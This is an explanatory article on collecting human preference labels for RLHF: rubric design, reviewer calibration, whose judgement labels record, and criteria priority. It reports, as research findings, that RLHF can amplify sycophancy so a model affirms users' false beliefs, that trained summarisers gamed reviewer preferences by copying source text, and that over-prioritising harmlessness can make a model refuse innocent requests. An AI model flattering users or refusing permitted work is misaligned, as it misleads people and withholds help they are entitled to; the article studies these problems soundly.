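# Writing rubrics and qualifying reviewers for human preference data

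## How preference labels are collected and used

A preference label is one person's recorded judgement of which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train language models (the systems behind chatbots) and to compare finished models. The person who judges is the reviewer, also called a labeler, annotator or rater in papers.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the brown stain on the bedroom ceiling has dried, so it must be fine to paint over it. Response A advises the user to find out where the water came from first. Response B agrees and explains which primer to use. A reviewer who reads both and picks A produces one label. The prompt, the responses and the choice are stored together, and many projects also ask how much better the chosen response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public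 dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Reviewers chose among six degrees of preference and gave a reason in a sentence or two.

A preference label is relative, so the chosen answer need not be correct. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, one less so than the other. Lambert also gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

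Most reviewers whose labels go into training are paid, and many work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for the developer. For the NVIDIA dataset, the vendor Scale AI supplied reviewers for general, scientific and programming questions, and a translation company, Translated, supplied them for thirteen languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them reviewed each comparison. Reviewers of science questions had a relevant degree, and reviewers of programming questions had worked as software engineers. Ordinary users also produce labels when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side and they choose the one they prefer.

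### From labels to scores

The main use of preference labels in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for bringing a model's behaviour into line with human goals. The developer first uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the reviewers' choices as well as possible. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

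P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If the reward model gives the cautious answer about the ceiling a score of 1.5 and the agreeable one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers the cautious answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

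The training procedure then compares the prediction with the label. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reviewer's choice. If the reviewer picked A, the error is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the reviewer picked B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the procedure makes a larger adjustment, moving the two scores towards each other. Over many labels, the difference between the scores settles where the predicted probability matches the observed share. If 73 of 100 reviewers prefer A, the difference settles at ln(73/27), very nearly 1.

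Once the reward model is trained, the developer has the chatbot generate responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. In both cases, a small number of labels influences a great deal of the chatbot's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used at most 60,000 labels per task to train a reward model that then scored two million responses.

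### How a labelling error becomes a behaviour

Random labeling mistakes do limited harm. If 80% of reviewers would prefer the cautious ceiling answer when paying attention, and one label in ten is reversed at random, the share of labels favoring it falls to 74%. The difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the cautious answer still scores higher.

When most reviewers make an error in the same direction, the wrong answer can end up with the higher score. Suppose the instructions don't cover users who state a false belief, and reviewers tend to like the answer that agrees with the user, so 55% of them pick B. The difference is now −0.20, which puts the wrong answer ahead. Buying more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of −0.20 more precise. The error also spreads to topics other than ceilings, because the reward model generalises from what the winning responses have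 in common, which here is agreement with the user.

Optimising the model against these scores then amplifies the reviewers' lean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/c), where r is its score and c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeable answers score 0.20 higher, as above, because reviewers prefer them 55 to 45. With c at 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer rise from 1:4 to about 1.9:1, so the chatbot agrees 65% of the time. With c at 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time. Real training only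 approximates this limit, so the percentages show only direction and rough scale.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect fails to appear when a model almost never gives the agreeable answer to begin with, because training has little to amplify. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrective ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it, even if corrective answers score higher on average.

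Ziegler and colleagues asked reviewers to pick the best of several summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. After the models were trained on these labels, 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries were copied whole from the source. Reviewers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

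The researchers partly explain reviewers' preference for copied text by its accuracy, since a copied sentence is nearly always true to its source. They found that 26 of 30 and 29 of 30 of the copying model's summaries were accurate on the two tasks, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model on each. But accuracy hardly explains why reviewers ranked copied text above what people had written. The researchers suspected that some reviewers were checking for copying because the check is quick, and concluded that reviewers' notion of quality differed from the one they had meant to teach. They inferred this from the results, without observing the reviewers at work.

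### Why projects began to calibrate

Reviewers in the 2019 study chose the best of four options, so two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time. Two of the authors later labelled a sample of 100 items from each of two tasks: continuing a story in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts.

| How often two people chose the same option | Positive continuation | Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
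| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two reviewers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a reviewer | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and reviewers; the fuller breakdown in its appendix, followed here, assigns those numbers to pairs of reviewers.)

The last row shows that even the people who designed the task agreed with each other only about six times in ten, so nobody could expect 100% from reviewers. Reviewers' agreement with the designers was about half of the way from chance to the designers' own level on continuations, and a little over a third of the way on summaries. On summaries, reviewers also agreed with each other more often than with the designers. The margins of error are too wide to rely on that gap, though it is what one would expect if reviewers shared a standard of their own.

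For quality control in the study, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted reviewers using a short description and about 100 examples labelled by the researchers. It then collected items on which several of these reviewers agreed and mixed them into the work of a larger pool of freelancers to filter out those who did badly. Freelancers were therefore judged mostly against the trusted reviewers' consensus, with only occasional comparison against the researchers' own answers. If the trusted reviewers had all misunderstood the task in the same way, the filter would have kept freelancers who shared the misunderstanding. Labels also went into training as they arrived, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels.

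A year later, much the same group at OpenAI tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They switched to collecting labels in large batches, which gave them time to check the data, and changed how they worked with reviewers. They first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few reviewers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New reviewers, from the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, went through paid training on a shared set of items. For some of these comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimums for speed and for agreement with them.

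Checking went on after the real work had started. Between 10% and 20% of each reviewer's items came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare reviewers with one another and show them where they differed. From time to time the researchers labelled items again themselves. They also put the same type of comparison into most batches, to see whether the reviewers' preferences were shifting over the months, and answered questions in a chat room and on video calls. This is calibration in the sense used for preference data: bringing reviewers to apply the instructions in the same way, and measuring whether they do. (The word has another meaning in statistics, to do with how well stated probabilities match outcomes.)

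Reviewers now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, a difference within the margins of error. These comparisons had two options, so chance agreement was 50%, and the 77% is not directly comparable with the previous year's 44% and 38%. Still, reviewers had gone from agreeing with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another to agreeing about as often. The 77% is somewhat high because it comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model and leaves out items on which either person was indifferent. Across all the data used to train the reward model, estimated agreement between reviewers and researchers was 73%.

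Reviewers' preference for copied text also changed. In 2019, they preferred the opening three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. In the 2020 study, this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Reviewers still preferred the opening sentences of news articles to human-written summaries, but the researchers checked these cases by hand and mostly agreed with the reviewers. Some of what had looked like a labelling fault in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgement of weak reference summaries, and researchers had to do the task themselves to tell the two apart.

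It is hard to tell how much each step contributed, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the models, the data and the handling of reviewers all at once. They found that leaving out the reviewers with the poorest agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. This suggests that the instructions and feedback contributed more to the gain than removing reviewers did, though they did not test this.

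### What developers still buy human labels for

Other training signals have since replaced some human labels. In mathematics, logic and competitive programming, a program can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. Wang and colleagues argue that people are still needed where no such check exists, as with an engaging story, because no rule can verify its pace and plot. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses instead of a person. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it.

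AI developers' disclosures show that they still collect human preference data. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's (2026) public summary of Gemini's training data both list human preference data among the material for the later stages of training. None of these documents gives a quantity. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models. Preference labels are also used to evaluate models. On the public site Arena, for example, visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie.

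Lambert describes a smaller data contract, at around $500,000, that might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches because of quality problems. A project that settles its instructions before the contract starts loses fewer paid weeks this way.

### A project from rubric to production

A hypothetical company wants to improve a chatbot's answers to household questions about repairs, money and health. It plans to buy labels for 20,000 comparisons, each between two answers to the same question, and has 50 candidate reviewers. If it accepts every candidate, each reviewer would judge 400 pairs to provide one label per comparison, or 1,200 to provide three. If one question in twenty comes from a user with a mistaken belief, like the one about the ceiling, the labels on 1,000 comparisons depend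 on whether the instructions cover that situation.

Before buying labels in volume, the company decides whose judgement they should record and writes a rubric that names, defines and ranks the criteria. It chooses a scale and sets rules for ties and for items that reviewers cannot decide. It then tries all this on a small pilot batch, studies the disagreements, and revises the text with the reviewers' help. Next it trains candidates and gives them a qualification test, which it scores against answers fixed in advance. Those who pass begin production, where they label the real data, and the company checks their first batches before releasing the rest.

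## Deciding whose judgement the labels should record

Suppose a user asks the household chatbot to suggest a gift of about $40 for a sister-in-law who has just taken up gardening. Response A recommends a good pair of secateurs and explains why in one sentence. Response B lists ten ideas under four headings. Neither contains a false statement. The company's product team prefers the short answer, but six in ten reviewers pick the long one.

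Whether those six are wrong depends on what the company wants the labels for. If the labels should match the product team's judgement, the six are wrong and need more training. If the labels should show what users like, the six may have told the company something it did not know, and training them to pick the short answer would lose that information. The company has to decide which it wants before it writes the rubric, because ranking brevity above coverage would mean choosing the product team's judgement.

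### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles that reviewers can play. In one, called extension, reviewers answer as they think the designers would, because the designers have no time to judge thousands of comparisons themselves. The designers may overrule any label they disagree with. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, is one example. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences". They answered reviewers' questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing reviewers.

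Under the evidence model, reviewers know something the designers do not, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what some community prefers. Reviewers need expertise to judge facts, but for preferences they need only resemble the people whose preferences the company wants to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* classifies Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model. Anthropic let reviewers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

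The usual argument for pooling evidence about facts is Condorcet's jury theorem. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often than a single reviewer. In the stained ceiling example, 55% of reviewers preferred the wrong answer, so each had a 45% chance of being right, and a majority of three would be right only 43% of the time.

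When reviewers have authority, their choice binds the designers because of who the reviewers are. The argument for this is about legitimacy. On some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, reasonable people go on disagreeing and no outside standard settles the answer. A handful of developers has no obvious claim to decide these questions for everyone else. A single paid reviewer doesn't either, so the reviewers must form a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree to let them decide. One example is jury learning, in which a system learns to predict each reviewer's labels and the operator chooses which groups, in what proportions, determine whether a comment counts as toxic. Even this leaves much of the authority with the designers, because the operator picks the jury.

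A developer can consult the public and still make the final decision itself. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contested prompts by their own preference. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. It adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others, and set the rest aside because of its principles or because they weren't feasible.

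A project can spoil its data by confusing reviewers' own preferences with the company's standards. If a company recruits a cross-section of users and then removes those who disagree with its staff, the remaining reviewers no longer represent users. Vague instructions do similar damage, because when reviewers are asked to pick the more "helpful" answer, some will guess at company policy while others report their own taste.

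### Prescriptive and descriptive guidance

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guidance, meaning the whole document that reviewers work from. Reviewers apply one stated belief under prescriptive guidance and their own beliefs under descriptive guidance. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind superior, but argue that a project that fails to choose between them ends up with data that serves no clear use. Under prescriptive guidance, a disagreement means that a reviewer has misapplied the text or that the text is inadequate. Under descriptive guidance, it may be a mistake or a difference in belief that the project set out to record, and these are hard to tell apart without a right answer to compare against.

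They illustrated the difference with 200 Twitter posts, which three groups of 20 people labelled as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the group giving personal views, chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, so 73.9% is a poor result for anyone who wants a single standard. The group given the short definition did no better, and its members disagreed with each other on much the same posts. A company that wants its own standard applied therefore has to write it out at length. However, the experiment used yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons of responses, and high agreement shows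 only that people applied the same criteria, not that the criteria were good.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to language-model data and found that some projects fell on both sides of it. For example, Ziegler and colleagues described judging summaries as subjective and, on the same page, referred to disagreement as "noise".

Guidance should be prescriptive for extension, and descriptive for authority and for evidence about preferences. Evidence about facts needs some of both, because the company prescribes the question and how to check it but leaves the answer to the reviewer.

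### The gift question under each role

Under extension, the gift question can serve as a gold item, which is a question whose answer the company fixes in advance to train or test reviewers. The correct answer is A because the product team decided it is, so a reviewer who picks B has made an error.

Neither response contains a mistake, so the item has no gold answer on factual grounds. It would have one if B had recommended lilies as safe for a house with cats, because lilies are poisonous to cats. A dissenting label would then be a reason to check the claim.

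If the company wants evidence about users' preferences, the result should be the percentage of users who prefer each response. Nobody can be wrong about their own taste, so labels that disagree with the majority are part of the result. If 60 of 100 representative users pick B, the share among all users is about 60%, give or take 10 points. With ten users, the margin is about 30 points. A majority vote among three users hides the split, and if the true share for B is 60%, A will still win 35% of the time.

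Under the authority model, B wins by 60 votes to 40, so the company trains for long answers even though its product team dislikes them. The 40 votes for A are not errors. Few companies would let a binding vote decide how long gift advice should be, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats style as largely for the designers to decide, because a company has an interest in how its product addresses people.

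The losing response may also be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people judging them. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' view that different cultural frames lie behind the choices.

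### What the choice changes in the project

The roles lead to different tests, different recruits and different uses of conflicting labels.

| Role | Gold items | Pass mark | Recruits | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Written by the designers | Agreement with the designers | People who can learn the designers' standard | Resolve; the designers have the last word |
| Evidence about facts | Written by experts, with sources | Accuracy | People with relevant knowledge | Resolve by checking, or by majority |
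| Evidence about preferences | None on taste | Attention only | A sample of users | Keep as percentages |
| Authority | None on the question to be decided | Attention only | A random or representative sample of the public | Settle by a voting rule; keep the count |

Even where no answer is wrong, a company can screen out people who do not read the responses. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) started with criteria for a good answer that participants in OpenAI's survey had written and rated. They removed entries such as "+1" and demands that an answer be neutral and also take a side, then published the rest in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the economy, it includes both taking a clear stance and presenting both sides. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt,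 which for this question include presenting both sides. Each version predicted a little over 60% of people's choices between new answers, but the researchers caution that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Recording views also takes far more people per item. Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture requires dozens of people, if not hundreds. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. That is more than is usual in the field, but it still leaves wide margins of error for any single prompt. The household project's budget covers 60,000 labels, enough for 20,000 comparisons with three labels each but only 600 with labels from 100 users each. The project also has only 50 candidates, too few to provide 100 people's opinions on a comparison.

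Training can erase disagreement even when the labels record it. If the reward model learns from every label on the gift question, it will score B higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With the penalty from the sycophancy example set to 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave long and short answers equally often would give the long one 98% of the time after training. To serve both groups, the company would need something other than a single score, such as a setting for answer length. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends recording who disagrees with whom, and on which items, before deciding what a system should do about it.

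Some evidence suggests that keeping individual ratings helps even when everyone uses the same model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings from American and German participants. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Majority voting also leaves fewer training examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data rather than from preserving disagreement.

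### The dispute over a single standard

A company that promises careful health advice needs all its reviewers to reward care, and a single standard helps them do so consistently. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare reviewers to judges, who also weigh conflicting principles but are guided by precedent and can have their decisions reviewed. The researchers found that reviewers in two public datasets on safety often used their discretion arbitrarily.

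A written standard also makes the company accountable, because it cannot blame reviewers for what it told them to reward. Outsiders can read the belief behind the labels and object to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes this argument for a public reference point.

This accountability depends on publication, because the public cannot challenge a standard that only paid reviewers see. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation for six model families and found that it was often unclear who had the authority to choose the objectives. Developers also rarely specified which objective took priority when two conflicted.

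The chief objection to a single standard is that it presents the designers' view as human preference. Once the data records the product team's taste as "preferred", later users cannot tell whose preference it was. Kirk and colleagues warn of local views passing for universal ones. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) adds that discarding dissent is unfair and also loses knowledge, because the minority may understand the matter best. Its example is hate speech, which people with experience of it may recognise when others do not.

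Defenders can reply that the labels still reflect someone's standard when the criteria are left undefined. As Kirk and colleagues also point out, that standard comes from whoever took part, often a few American crowdworkers, and is harder to see. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the recorded views may not be settled preferences. A company that describes its data as "our product team's standard, applied by trained reviewers" misleads nobody, which answers much of the objection. But it still hasn't shown that its standard should govern questions on which its users reasonably differ.

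### Splitting one project

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends using separate procedures for separate qualities. The household company could set a standard for factual accuracy and record users' views on tone and length. For accuracy, it would ask trained reviewers which answer contains fewer or less serious errors. Plumbers, nurses and other specialists would write the gold items used to test candidate reviewers, and the company would check disputed labels against a source. For tone, it would ask ordinary users which answer they would rather have received, and store every reply under an anonymous code.

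The budget of 60,000 labels would cover two accuracy labels on each of the 20,000 comparisons and leave 20,000 labels for tone, enough for 100 users to judge each of 200 comparisons. The product team might still choose short answers to gift questions, but it would know roughly how many users prefer longer ones.

The company has to separate the two questions carefully. In the ceiling example, whether the answer corrects the user is a matter of accuracy, and how gently it does so is a matter of tone. If users judged both together, their preference for answers that agree with them would get back into the data through the tone labels.

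Assessing accuracy also involves judgement. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that medical experts can disagree over clinical data for good reasons, so the company should keep the dissenting labels and the reasons for them even after it has settled the disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that clarifying an ambiguous instruction often means making a choice about values. For example, deciding whether an answer about headaches must mention seeing a doctor means deciding how much risk is acceptable, even though the question sounds factual.

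The split also doesn't determine which answer to prefer when the more accurate one is curt and the friendlier one contains an error. The company has to decide how much each quality counts, or ask its users to decide.

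## Writing the criteria and their order of priority

To draft its rubric, the company names each criterion, describes the behaviour that meets it, adds examples, and decides which criterion takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI did all of this in its instructions for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt in which OpenAI asked reviewers to look for three qualities.

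| Criterion | Definition | Examples of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does what the user intended and helps them finish the task | Answers the question the user meant to ask; asks for clarification if the request is too confusing; does not ramble |
| Truthful | Is accurate and does not mislead | Adds no invented details to a summary; corrects a false premise |
| Harmless | Does no harm to people, property, the environment or important institutions | Gives no bad real-world advice; does not denigrate a group |

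The examples settle questions that the definitions leave open. One example in the instructions asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, which she never did, and the instructions require the answer to reject the premise. A reviewer who knows only that answers should be accurate might accept a reply that the reasons are unclear. The same example would guide a reviewer judging a reply to the user who thinks a dry stain means the ceiling is fine.

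### Describing behaviour that a reviewer can see

Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked reviewers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because reviewers had to speculate about how someone might use the text. Toxic text is harmful in a customer chatbot, for example, but a developer might need it to train a toxicity filter. Reviewers instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. They could answer most of these from the text alone.

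*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where OpenAI's safety guidance left a gap. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some reviewers favoured the ones with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The InstructGPT instructions asked for sensitivity to international users, with the meaning of "football" as an example, but a reviewer might not connect that with a phone number. A more specific rule would require contact details to work where the user lives, or require the reply to ask where that is.

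To avoid such gaps, Mu and colleagues broke their policy into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "the response refuses the request" and "the response criticises the user's values". Responses are ranked by which statements are true of them. Where a chatbot should refuse, a refusal without criticism ranks highest, a refusal with criticism ranks lower, and a response that complies ranks lowest. They wrote the statements for a language model to check, but the approach also suits human reviewers.

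When a criterion is only a few words long, reviewers have to decide for themselves what it means. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. For "naturalness", reviewers chose the more human-like response. They declared a tie in 95% of the French comparisons and 2.5% of the Hindi ones, although the prompts in both languages came from the same 20 English originals. A gap this wide suggests that the French and Hindi reviewers were looking for different things, though part of it may be because chatbots differ more from one another in Hindi than in French.

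### When two criteria conflict

In 10.2% of the PRIMEAPE comparisons, reviewers preferred one response on one criterion and the other on a different criterion. At that rate, the order of priority could decide about 2,000 of the household project's 20,000 comparisons. The number might well be higher, because Mikhailov and colleagues favoured questions that need no specialist knowledge, whereas the household questions include health and money.

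For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, reviewers received a rule for conflicts. As a procedure, it runs like this:

1. Start by preferring the more truthful and harmless output.
2. Switch to the more helpful output only if all three of these conditions hold: (a) it is much more helpful; (b) it is only slightly less truthful or harmless; and (c) the task is not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.
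3. If the outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user.
4. If the task does not make clear which one that is, record a tie.

For borderline cases, reviewers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Suppose a user asks how to bleed a radiator. One answer covers every step but recommends doing it monthly, which is too often. The other is correct but only tells the user to open the valve. The reviewer should prefer the first answer because it is much more helpful, its error is slight, and home heating is not on the list of high-stakes domains. If the question were about giving ibuprofen to a child, and the fuller answer again had a small error, condition (c) would not be met and the reviewer should prefer the correct answer.

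The rule depends on the words "much", "slightly" and "high stakes", which reviewers can interpret differently. Because the list of domains ends in "etc.", two careful reviewers might disagree about whether replacing a light switch is high stakes, and so choose opposite answers. The question for borderline cases adds to the difficulty by asking for reviewers' own preferences when they are supposed to apply the company's standard.

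Ouyang and colleagues had reviewers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They didn't put harmlessness first in training because that would mean teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it might then refuse innocent ones too. Another reason was that the right amount of caution varies between applications.

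Even so, OpenAI used different rules to train and evaluate the model. Both rules favour the fuller answer on the radiator question, but on the ibuprofen question the training rule favours the fuller answer and the evaluation rule favours the correct one. A company that changes its order of priority should record which version applied to each label, or someone may later combine labels that contradict each other.

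Weights are an alternative to a strict order. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, gives each criterion a weight between −5 and 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum. The drawback is that optional criteria can make up for a mandatory failure. A response that misses a mandatory criterion worth 5 but meets two optional ones worth 3 each gets 6 points, more than a response that meets only the mandatory one. A company that wants nothing to compensate for dangerous advice has to put safety first in a strict order, even if it uses weights for everything else.

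### One overall judgement or several scores

Reviewers can score each criterion separately or say which response is better overall. For *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had reviewers score every response on five attributes, each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The table shows how closely the other four attributes correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and its predecessor. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

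| Correlation with helpfulness | First HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943 squared). Predictions of helpfulness from correctness alone would typically be off by about 0.4 points. A separate correctness score therefore adds little as a training signal, but it can still help with diagnosis. If helpfulness falls while correctness holds steady, factual errors are probably not the cause.

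Wang and colleagues attribute the high correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores to the quality of the responses. Nearly all were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so helpfulness depended mostly on factual accuracy. But reviewers gave all the scores for a response together, and someone who found it helpful may have scored it higher for correctness too. The correlation alone can't separate these explanations, but the company could test the second by having different people score correctness and helpfulness on a sample of responses.

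Verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness, so scoring it separately adds information. The researchers argue that training a reward model to predict length separately helps keep it from treating length as quality, which can happen when it is trained only on preferences.

Separate scores take time, however. Five scores for each of two responses would turn the household project's 60,000 labels into 600,000 ratings. In PRIMEAPE, reviewers gave a preference and a written reason on each of four criteria and on overall quality. Each comparison took them 12 minutes on average, or $5 at $25 an hour, so 60,000 labels would cost $300,000. Many of the separate judgements would also be ties. The PRIMEAPE reviewers declared a tie in 94.6% of their safety judgements, compared with 13.8% of their overall ones. The household company could still catch the rare unsafe answers by giving reviewers a box to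 tick instead of asking for a safety score.

Splitting a judgement into separate questions does not reliably improve it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared language models' ratings with existing human ratings using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters order pairs of items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well responses followed instructions, its tau with human raters was 0.536 for a single overall score, 0.464 when it answered a series of yes-or-no questions one at a time, and 0.167 when it answered them all at once. The researchers suspect that the lower agreement is partly due to scoring each response by its share of "yes" answers, which counts every question equally.

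For the later dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked for one overall preference, but added criteria where the general guidelines fell short. On programming questions, reviewers also checked whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed an established coding style. On questions in languages other than English, they penalised responses in the wrong language, usually any language other than the prompt's. Reviewers could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. The household company could likewise use one short rubric for all its questions and add a line for some topics, such as checking doses and units in health answers.

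### How much the wording matters

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rubric affects people's choices. They selected 1,147 difficult comparisons from existing datasets, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, experts wrote a list of yes-or-no checks, usually four to six, without seeing the responses. Two experts drafted lists independently, and a senior reviewer merged them.

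Two people then judged a random sample of 100 comparisons, using either the experts' rubrics or ones that Google's Gemini had written. Gemini judged the same comparisons. The table shows how often each judge chose the response that the original dataset marked as better. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

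On the full set, seven models were right 73% to 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves. The 31-point drop among people is far too large to be due to chance. But nobody in the sample judged without a rubric, so the drop doesn't show whether Gemini's rubrics made people's judgments worse or merely failed to help. The comparisons were also harder than usual, and newer models may write better rubrics.

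In one example of what the generated rubrics missed, a user gave a figure of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asked what the savings would be, but left out the interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to point this out and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked only the arithmetic, so a response that assumed a rate of 3% beat one that asked.

The household company can't copy this method exactly, because the experts wrote a new rubric for every prompt. Writing rubrics for 20,000 prompts at ten minutes each would take more than 3,000 hours. The company needs a general rubric, with criteria broad enough to cover problems like a missing interest rate without naming them.

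Good criteria did not always determine which response was chosen. In one case, a model judge noted that a response failed a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the judge counted how many requirements each response met, although the rubric made two of them mandatory. Human reviewers with an unranked list would also have to decide for themselves which criteria matter most, which is another reason to write down the order of priority.

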